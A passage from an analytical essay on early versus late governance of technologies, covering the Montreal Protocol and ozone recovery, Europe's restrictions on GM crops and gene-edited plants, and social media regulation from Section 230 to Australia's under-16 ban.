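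*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) also examined how ozone loss would affect plants and the climate. Strong ultraviolet light slows plant growth, so plants and soils take up less carbon and more carbon dioxide (CO2) stays in the air. The researchers combined models of ozone loss, plant damage, the carbon cycle and climate, and again assumed that CFC use grew by 3 percent a year, according to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*.

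In this world the ozone layer collapses by the 2040s, and by 2050 ultraviolet light in the mid-latitudes is stronger than in today's tropics, the University of Exeter reports. Across several scenarios, land stores 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, according to Coastal Review. Young and colleagues calculate that this would add 115 to 235 parts per million of CO2 to the air and warm the planet by another 0.5 to 1.0 degrees Celsius. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total additional warming at 2.5 degrees by 2100, most of it from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

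The warming figure depends on the growth assumption in two ways, since slower growth would mean both less plant damage and less greenhouse gas. It also relies on estimates of how plants would respond to far more ultraviolet light than most have ever experienced, which is one reason to treat the range for plants as rough.

People would also have reacted long before 2065, because a year-round ozone hole and rising rates of sunburn would surely have led to some kind of ban even without a treaty in 1987. In a Lancaster University press release that Advanced Science News quotes, Young said that "we can hope that we never would have reached the catastrophic world" of the simulation. A more realistic comparison is with a treaty signed ten or twenty years later. That difference would be much smaller than 67 percent of the ozone layer, but still large, because the stock of CFCs would have grown throughout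 the delay and taken decades to shrink. The researchers suggest using ozone depletion to study "delay or dilution" of global policy, according to Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021).

### When the ozone layer will recover

If countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the 2022 international scientific assessment. The executive summary of the next assessment, which updates the underlying trends, is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

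The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals that deplete it leave the atmosphere slowly. WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and, 25 years later, had fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence about the treaty, because the weather affects it so much. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, and at its peak it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and adds that it would have been larger without the fall in ozone-destroying chemicals. The hole was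 wide but not exceptionally deep, because ozone above the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units (the usual measure of the ozone layer's thickness), compared with a record low of 92 in 2006.

Stronger evidence comes from patterns that weather alone is unlikely to produce. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared satellite records with simulations by month and altitude, and found that ozone has been increasing in the pattern that models predict when chlorine declines.

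A gap in the treaty threatens the recovery dates. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because negotiators expected this use to decline and only about 0.5 percent to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Communications* that found feedstock use instead grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent leaks. Together these figures imply that leaks in 2024 were about 19 times what the negotiators' assumed rate would have given for 2000.

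The study estimates that the leaks could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, until about 2073. That implies recovery there in about 2066 without the leaks, so the study evidently measures recovery differently from the assessment that gives 2040. The length of the delay is therefore more useful than the final date.

### Why the treaty worked

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. One reason is that CFCs were less entrenched than half a century of use suggested. People wanted cold food, foam and clean circuit boards, and they seldom cared which chemical provided them. Some substitutes were ready in 1987, but others existed only in laboratories, and a firm deadline gave companies a reason to develop them. The treaty therefore helped create some of the substitutes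 that contributed to its success.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American company DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. These companies were easy to monitor, and they had the skills to make substitutes, so a ban on CFCs gave them a new market for those substitutes. DuPont resisted controls for years, but it supported an international limit in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

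The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so a country could not profit by attracting the industry that others were closing. Poorer countries received extra time and, from 1990, money from the Multilateral Fund to switch to other chemicals. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

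Scheduled review was probably the most original feature. Expert panels reassess the science, the environmental effects and the technology at least every four years. Governments can then speed up the cuts for chemicals already listed without waiting for every country to ratify a new agreement. This let them start with a 50% cut that many countries could accept and tighten it as the evidence and the substitutes improved. Collingridge would have called this corrigibility, although he had mostly looked for it in technologies.

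Regular review also helped governments deal with a side effect of replacing CFCs. Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

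It is impossible to tell from a single treaty how much each of these features contributed, but the low cost of acting surely made all of them easier to agree on. The American government estimated in the late 1980s that the Montreal limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Under the decision rule for early control, those figures justify acting if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 0.6 percent. The estimate overstates the benefit of acting early because it compares the limits with never having any controls. But even if a later treaty could have secured nine tenths of the benefit, the threshold would be only about 6 percent, and by 1987 the evidence supported a much higher probability than that.

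### The unexpected CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling about half as fast as before. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but they should leak less each year. The measurements implied that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, which suggested unreported new production.

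The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam manufacturers in China who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

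Seven years of extra emissions at that rate come to about 90,000 tonnes, compared with roughly five million tonnes of CFC-11 already in the atmosphere. Because the harm depends on the total that has accumulated, a violation that scientists detect within a few years does limited damage, but the same violation over several decades could undo much of the recovery.

Detection depended on measuring the air, because official production reports showed nothing wrong, and on having stations downwind of the factories, which many regions lack. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their meeting in November 2026, governments discussed adding stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed a persistent gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and the larger amounts that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements.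 They asked for more research and voluntary data sharing.

### Why carbon dioxide is harder to control

CO2 also accumulates, but the warming it causes does not fade as CFCs do. Plants and oceans absorb part of each year's emissions, but a substantial share stays in the air for many centuries. After emissions stop, the slow fall in CO2 tends to cool the planet, while the oceans are still warming in response to past emissions. These effects roughly cancel, so temperatures stay near their peak. Warming from CO2 is therefore roughly proportional to the total people have emitted.

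In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated this warming at about 0.45 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. Ten more years at that rate would add 400 billion tonnes and about 0.18 degrees of warming (400/1,000 × 0.45), or between 0.11 and 0.25 degrees across the likely range. If countries immediately halved their emissions, the same ten years would add about 0.09 degrees.

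Ending CFC production allowed the ozone layer to start healing, and the extra chlorine left by a decade's delay in banning CFCs gradually disappears. Ending CO2 emissions would mostly just stop further warming. The warming added by a decade's delay in cutting them would last for many generations unless people removed CO2 from the air.

Methane, another greenhouse gas, lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere. A lasting cut in emissions therefore reduces the amount in the air within a few decades, and a delay in controlling it is easier to make up for.

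CFCs and fossil fuels also differ economically. CFCs were specialised products made by a small number of companies, while fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy and are burned by millions of businesses and billions of people. Solar power, wind power and batteries have become much cheaper, but replacing fossil fuels also means replacing power stations, vehicles, furnaces and heating systems that can last for decades. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that governments can limit damage that accumulates after a technology has spread, but weaker evidence that they can do so when the technology is as entrenched as fossil fuels.

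## Genetically modified crops in Europe: the disputed value of early restriction

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry DNA that scientists have changed in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new ones in 1998, when very few European farmers had grown any, so binding controls came before wide use there. Whereas governments acted late on CFCs, a hazard that proved real, Europe acted early on GM crops, and after thirty years of planting elsewhere nobody has shown that the food makes people ill. Critics say this precaution did more harm than good, while defenders answer that illness was never the only concern.

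### From a temporary halt to permanent rules

Member states imposed the halt without a law. New crops needed their approval, and in June 1999 France, Italy and three other countries announced that they would block applications until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Many Europeans distrusted food regulators because in 1996 the British government had admitted, after years of reassuring the public, that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people.

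In 2001 the EU passed a new directive that required a risk assessment of each GM crop before planting or sale, monitoring afterwards, and a fresh approval at least every ten years. The directive follows the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protective measures. Laws passed in 2003 also required labels on food in which GM material makes up more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a type of sweetcorn for import, and most later approvals were also for imports. Since then, European farmers have grown almost no GM crop except an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, which is grown mainly in Spain.

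The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that bans in six European countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The ruling did not address whether GM food was safe, and it left Europe free to require approval. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing that the crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries did so, along with parts of Belgium and the United Kingdom.

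Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place and need not add a foreign gene. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 directive covered it. The directive exempts plants bred by the older method of using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. A plant with one deliberate mutation therefore faced stricter rules than a plant with thousands of random ones.

### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

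The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) reverses much of that ruling. It exempts "category 1" plants, which nature or ordinary breeding could also have produced, from the GM rules. Breeders using gene editing may delete any amount of DNA. They may insert or replace up to 20 DNA letters at a time, with at most three such changes in the coding part of a gene. They may also add genes from plants that can cross with the crop. The total limit is 20 changes per copy of the genome, or 40 in barley, which has two copies, and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

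Other gene-edited plants fall into category 2. They still need authorisation and food labels, and countries may still ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide always belong in category 2, however small the edit. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules, which, according to the regulation, need no change at present.

According to the European Commission, the new law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover gene-edited plants until then. Europe will therefore have taken ten years to change the result of the 2018 ruling.

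### What happened where farmers planted GM crops

In 2019 farmers in 29 countries planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops, according to the industry-backed organisation ISAAA, compared with just over 100,000 in the EU. The US National Academies reviewed over 900 studies for their 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops* and found no substantiated evidence that GM food was riskier to eat than other food. They also compared trends in cancer, kidney disease, obesity and allergies in North America with those in Western Europe, where people eat far less GM food, and found no differences that GM food would explain.

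American regulators had approved one GM maize only for animals because they could not rule out an allergic reaction in people. In 2000, it turned up in taco shells. Health officials tested people who reported reactions and found no sign that the maize had caused them. But the episode showed that a rule separating animal feed from human food could fail.

The largest review of farm results, by Klümper and Qaim (2014), combined 147 studies. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 percent, cut pesticide use by 37 percent and raised farmers' profits by 68 percent. The gains were greater in poorer countries, and insect-resistant crops raised yields more than herbicide-tolerant ones. Some of the measured gains may arise because better farmers adopt new seed first. The National Academies found no sign that GM crops had sped up the long-term rise in American yields. Both findings are plausible, since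 insect-resistant crops prevent large losses where farmers lack good insecticides but add little where farmers already control pests. European yields would probably have risen by much less than 22 percent.

The average change in pesticide use combines opposite effects for insecticides and herbicides. Perry and colleagues (2016) studied American farms from 1998 to 2011 and found that growers of insect-resistant maize used about 11 percent less insecticide than other maize growers, while growers of herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28 percent more herbicide than other soybean growers. These figures are by weight, which is a poor measure of harm because glyphosate, the main herbicide on GM fields, is less toxic to people than several of the products it replaced.

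Resistant weeds are the clearest harm. A farmer with glyphosate-tolerant crops can spray the whole field without killing the crop. Many farmers relied on that one chemical year after year, so the few weeds that survived it multiplied. More than 50 weed species now have glyphosate-resistant populations. The first appeared in Australia in 1996 on land without GM crops, so the crops worsened a problem that heavy spraying can cause without them. Many American farmers went back to older herbicides such as dicamba, which drifted onto neighbours' fields and damaged their crops.

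Wildlife also suffered, though from herbicides rather than the pollen people first feared. In 1999 a laboratory test suggested that pollen from insect-resistant maize would kill monarch butterfly caterpillars, but field studies soon found the risk negligible. Meanwhile, herbicides were clearing fields of milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat. Pleasants and Oberhauser (2013) estimated that the American Midwest lost 58 percent of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Ecologists still dispute how much this loss contributed to the monarch's decline.

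### What the restriction cost

Park and colleagues (2011) estimated that European farmers lost between €443 million and €929 million a year because they could not plant GM crops already available elsewhere. That is roughly one or two euros a year for each EU resident. Kovak and colleagues (2022) calculated that wide planting in Europe would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5 percent of the emissions from EU farming, mostly because higher European yields would reduce the need to clear land elsewhere. That figure depends heavily on yield gains that Europe might not achieve.

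The most serious charge is that resistance to GM crops caused children's deaths in poor countries. Golden Rice contains two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated the harm of delaying the rice in India, where vitamin A deficiency caused the loss of about 2.3 million healthy years of life annually through death and disability.

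The estimate assumes that India could have introduced the rice in 2002 and uses a pessimistic forecast of its benefits. With future benefits discounted by 3 percent a year, a 2002 start would have saved a total of 5.57 million healthy life years and a 2012 start 4.14 million, so about 1.42 million were lost to the ten-year delay.

The assumption that the rice was ready in 2002 matters most. The first version had 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, so a child eating 150 grams a day would have received 240 micrograms. Later versions reached 35 micrograms per gram, or 5,250 a day, but breeders did not have them until 2005. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, a later date of readiness changes the result as follows.

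| Year the rice could have been ready | Healthy life years lost by waiting until 2012 |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.42 million |
| 2005 | 950,000 |
| 2008 | 520,000 |
| 2010 | 250,000 |
| 2012 or later | None |

The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover called the 2002 date "silly", according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). In an earlier article, *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, Stone reported that after more than 14 years of breeding in the Philippines, the best Golden Rice varieties still yielded less than the same rice without the new genes, and nobody had yet applied for approval. He thought protesters had little to do with this. He said in the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) that the test plot they destroyed in 2013 was one of many.

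Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve each "event", meaning one insertion of the genes at one place in a plant's DNA. Testing many events at once would have been faster but very expensive under those rules, so breeders chose one and crossed it into local varieties. That event lowered yields, and they had to start again with another. This is a good reply to the claim that the delay was purely technical, but it doesn't justify the 2002 date. A loss of several hundred thousand healthy life years by 2012 seems more defensible than 1.4 million, and even the lower figure holds only if Indian farmers would have planted the rice and families would have eaten it.

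Much of the estimated loss would also come after 2012, because new seed spreads slowly and adoption would always be ten years behind. The calculation assumes that the deficiency continues indefinitely, though supplements and better diets might reduce it. On the other hand, it leaves out some possible benefits, such as less stunted growth.

Wesseler and Zilberman also estimated how much the Indian government must have feared the rice in order to justify waiting. In their model, a delay makes sense only if the feared cost is at least

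Net benefit × (r + (1 − q) × h) / (r + h)

Here r is the discount rate (0.02955), q is the chance that the fears prove unfounded (0.5), and h is the yearly rate at which the truth emerges (0.1, meaning it takes ten years on average). The paper values a healthy life year at $500, which gives a net benefit of $2.76 billion and a minimum feared cost of $1.7 billion. It calls this cost the "economic power" of the opposition. If q were 0.9, the cost would fall to about $840 million. More importantly, waiting reveals a government's fears only if there is a finished product to approve, and India did not have one in 2002.

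Little of this loss is attributable to Europe in any case. Wesseler and Zilberman attribute the delay in India to domestic opposition. European campaigners and export markets may have encouraged that opposition, but nobody has measured how much.

### What defenders of the restriction say

Defenders of early restriction argue that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that GM crops are harmless. Comparing disease rates between continents can reveal a large effect but would miss a 2 percent rise in a common cancer, and until recently Americans could not tell from labels how much GM food they ate. This is true, but it applies equally to new varieties from ordinary breeding, which reach the market with far less testing. It is a stronger argument for better monitoring than for a ban on planting.

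The ecological argument has more evidence. Britain used the years of restriction to run large field trials, which found in 2003 that herbicide-tolerant beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds, while herbicide-tolerant maize left more. Those results support limits on particular crops and ways of spraying them, but not on insect-resistant maize or Golden Rice. Europe moved some of the damage abroad by importing GM soybeans from South America as animal feed.

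Another objection is that companies have too much control over seed. Four companies sell more than half of the world's commercial seed, and patents can stop farmers from replanting what they harvest. But strict rules probably made this worse by adding to development costs that few small breeders can afford. A 2011 industry survey put the cost of bringing one GM trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory work. The 2026 law addresses the problem more directly. Farmers keep the right to save and replant seed, and companies cannot patent traits that occur in nature, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). The first official assessment of how patents affect breeders and farmers will come a year after the new plants reach the market.

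Many people want to avoid GM food for reasons other than safety, which they can do only if they know what they are buying. Labels can protect that choice without preventing anyone from planting GM crops. The new law weakens this protection because it requires labels on category 1 seed but not on the food made from it. Shoppers who object will have to rely on organic food, in which the law bans such plants for now. According to a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), the European Parliament failed farmers, consumers and breeders.

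### How the restriction became entrenched

Collingridge worried that a technology would become too hard to change, but a rule restricting a technology can also become hard to change. The 1998 halt began as a pause while governments wrote labelling rules. Those rules were in place six years later, but many countries still opposed planting, and the 2015 opt-outs gave their bans a firmer legal basis. The 2018 ruling then extended a 2001 law to a method that breeders began using about a decade after the law was written.

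Trade made the restriction easier to keep. Europe imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it GM, so its livestock farmers never had to give up GM feed. Food companies built separate supply chains for GM-free products and would lose money if the distinction disappeared. Meanwhile, companies that wanted looser rules withdrew. In 2012 Germany's BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States, and in 2013 the American company Monsanto dropped most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe. Some poorer countries worried about losing European customers. During a famine in 2002, Zambia refused GM maize sent as food aid, citing concerns about both health and its exports.

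Public opinion changed more than the law did. British shoppers bought clearly labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, three years before supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their shelves. In EU surveys, 66 percent of people said in 2010 that they worried about GM food, while only 27 percent chose it from a list of concerns in 2019. The change in the question explains some of that fall, but concern probably did decline, while the rules for older GM crops stayed the same.

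Courts can also make caution a default that is hard to reverse. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in July 2021, and its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the state rice institute. Greenpeace and a farmers' group had brought the case. The court found no scientific consensus on safety and placed the burden of proof on "those desiring to change the status quo", the Inquirer reports. Under that reasoning, a country can keep a new crop out as long as some experts disagree about its safety. The national science academy, NAST PHL, objected in *766 more National Scientists, Academicians and top scientists signed* that the ruling needlessly delayed useful crops. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

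### What review clauses would have changed

The 2001 directive required the Commission to report on experience with GM crops every three years. In 2010 the Commission published a summary of 130 EU-funded research projects, which concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. Neither led to looser rules for planting. The United States loosened its limits on recombinant DNA within a few years because one agency could revise them as evidence arrived, whereas the European directive could be changed only if the Commission proposed it and the Parliament and the member states agreed.

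An expiry date would have forced a decision but might not have led to a better one. Member states repeatedly failed to reach the required majority either for or against individual GM crops. If the whole directive had been about to lapse, leaving GM crops unregulated, governments would probably have renewed it unchanged. A narrower clause could have worked better, such as one that moved a type of crop to a lighter review after ten years of wide planting elsewhere without serious harm, unless a majority of countries objected. Insect-resistant maize might have qualified by about 2006, while herbicide-tolerant crops would have stayed under full review because weeds had become resistant. Countries that objected for reasons other than safety would still have wanted a way to keep their bans.

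The 2026 law has a more detailed timetable. The Commission must report three to seven years after the first decision on a plant, and evaluate the law's effects on health, the environment and farming two to three years after that. If the first decision comes in early 2029, the evaluation will be due between 2034 and 2039. The Commission must then propose changes "where appropriate", but no part of the law lapses if it proposes none. The timetable covers only the new techniques, so it sets no date for reconsidering the rules on older GM crops.

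## Social media: risks that depend on how people behave

A social media platform affects a teenager differently depending on how many classmates use it, what they post and how the company arranges their posts. Europe's regulators could assess one GM crop at a time, because eating GM maize affects a person's health in the same way whatever the neighbours eat. On social media, users join because their friends have joined, advertisers pay for those users' attention, and the company redesigns the product to hold more of it. Social media therefore tests whether early governance can reduce harm that comes from how people respond to a product and to one another. It also spread fast, with the share of American adults who use it rising from 5 percent in 2005 to 79 percent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022).

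A platform can be popular without its users being glad it exists. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students said how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew they might receive a real offer, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

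| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when other students are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for all participating students on campus to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap", and students in this position most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Non-users would pay even more than users, which suggests that a platform also harms people who avoid it. But the dollar figures may exaggerate the wish to be rid of TikTok. About 60 percent of its users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without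 it. Some people may like the idea of a month off with friends without wanting the app abolished.

### Two laws that came before the platforms

In 1991 a US court cleared the online service CompuServe of liability for a defamatory post it had not reviewed. In 1995 another court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Trying to remove harmful posts therefore increased a company's legal risk. Congress fixed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that a service is not to be treated as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects companies that remove material in good faith.

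The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Edward Markey, one of its sponsors, had wanted the age to be 16. A site for a general audience had to comply only if it actually knew that a user was under 13. Most platforms therefore asked for a date of birth and turned away users who said they were under 13, but the law gave them little reason to check whether the answers were true.

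Both laws were early governance by any usual definition, because both passed before Facebook was founded in 2004. But Section 230 reduced legal control over platforms, and the privacy law gave companies a reason not to learn their users' ages. Whether early governance weakens the link between hazard and severity therefore depends on what the rules say, because an early rule can protect a hazard that nobody has noticed yet. Section 230 has also become hard to change. Companies built their businesses on it, and Congress has narrowed it substantially only once, in 2018, to deal with sex trafficking.

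Supporters of Section 230 reply that without it, websites would have had to choose between leaving everything up and hosting very little. Small forums, review sites and Wikipedia might have struggled to survive. This is a serious argument for some legal immunity, but it does not show that the immunity had to cover a company's own design choices as well as its users' words.

### What happened when Facebook reached a college

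Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They matched the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health, then compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that had not. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between colleges and of national trends that affected all of them equally.

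Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25 percent. Students also reported more harm to their academic work. The effects were larger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook probably did harm by encouraging people to compare their lives unfavourably with others'.

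The comparison fails if mental health was already changing differently at the colleges that got Facebook first. Braghieri and colleagues still found harm when they allowed for steady differences in trend between early and late groups, and when they compared students at the same college with longer and shorter exposure. It is harder to tell whether the result applies to modern platforms. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, the early site had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Today's effects could be larger or smaller. But if a site that simple did harm, rules against endless feeds and autoplaying videos would not remove all the harm.

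Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. The participants' reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized views on policy. In a later experiment with more than 35,000 people before the 2020 election, quitting Facebook for six weeks improved emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by about 0.04. Participants in such studies know that they have quit and may guess what the researchers expect, which could inflate the measured benefit.

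### Why researchers disagree about adolescents

Studies of adolescents have often found very little evidence that social media harms them. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 young people and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

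These numbers conflict less than they seem to. If half of a population is exposed to something that worsens mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, the exposure explains about 0.2 percent of the variation in mental health between people. The harm that Braghieri and colleagues found would therefore fall well below the figure that sceptics cite as negligible. Yet if depression rose by two percentage points among ten million students, 200,000 more of them would have it.

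Sceptics have better arguments than the small percentage. Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media, which would produce the correlation even if the platforms were harmless. Teenage distress has not risen everywhere that smartphones have spread. In the United States, changes in screening and medical coding account for some of the recorded increase. Platforms also help some isolated young people find friends and information, so an average effect near zero may combine real benefits and harms.

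People who think the harm is large, such as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, reply that many of the experiments lasted only a few days, long enough for withdrawal but too short for recovery. They also argue that studies of individuals miss effects on a whole group. Suppose average well-being at a school is 70 before a platform arrives, then falls to 65 among users and 62 among the few who stay out and miss invitations. Both groups are worse off on average than before, but comparing them would suggest that the platform adds three points, and a pupil paid to quit would probably feel worse.

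This argument deserves weight because the pricing experiment found that non-users are made worse off. But it can also be used to dismiss nearly all contrary evidence, since almost any weak result could be due to a group effect that the study missed. Only studies of changes to whole communities can test it, and the college study is one of the few. The evidence supports a small average harm among young adults, with larger effects on vulnerable people. For younger adolescents, it is suggestive but unsettled.

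### Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia has tried to change how all children under 16 use social media. Since 10 December 2025, a law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to keep them from holding accounts. A platform that fails can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents cannot consent to an exception. The law does not cover messaging services or most online games. It came long after social media use had become widespread. In 2024, 95 percent of Australians aged 13 to 15 reported using at least one of eight social media services, according to eSafety (2025), the country's online safety regulator.

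eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the law took effect and three months afterwards.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most others their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
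| Children who thought those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The survey of 803 is a better guide than other figures that look more impressive, because it followed the same children. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) cites regulator research in which account ownership fell from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, and says that platforms had restricted more than five million accounts. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, but many of them held several accounts, and the count includes accounts whose owners then opened new ones.

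Most evasion required little skill. Among children who kept accounts, 50.2 percent said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Children also commonly claimed to be 16 or older. The researcher Amrit Kaur Purba wrote, in a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, that passing a restriction does not mean it is enforced.

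An independent study also found little change. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and looked for a jump in use at age 16, where the restriction ends. They found no clear jump, and more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. But the study was too small to reliably detect a gap in daily use of less than about 45 percentage points. Its method also assumes that the law doesn't affect 16-year-olds, although they share classrooms and group chats with 15-year-olds. Daily use did fall from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. This may reflect a moderate effect that the main test could easily have missed.

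### Why a partial ban tends to unravel

A partly enforced rule on a social product may weaken over time, because each child who returns gives others a reason to return. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Australian teenagers from March and April 2026. Among those aged 14 and 15, 63.8 percent had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 percent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would have matched the older one without the ban, about 27 percent of its would-be users were obeying the ban (1 − 63.8/87.1). The true figure could be lower, since use rises with age even without a ban.

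In a second survey, teenagers under the ban said on average that 68 percent of their peers would have to quit before they would. If 27 of 100 pupils have quit, but only 20 are content to stay off when 27 do, seven go back. With fewer pupils now staying off, a few more return. Bursztyn and colleagues calculated from the answers they collected that this process would settle with about 15 percent staying off. Teenagers also thought that those who obeyed the ban were less popular, so the pupils whom others copy were more likely to stay online.

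Obedience fell, as predicted. The revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that the share obeying dropped from about 25 percent to about 5 percent in two months. Two of the researchers own stock in a company that makes digital wellness tools, which gives them an interest in alternatives to bans, but other surveys found broadly similar low figures.

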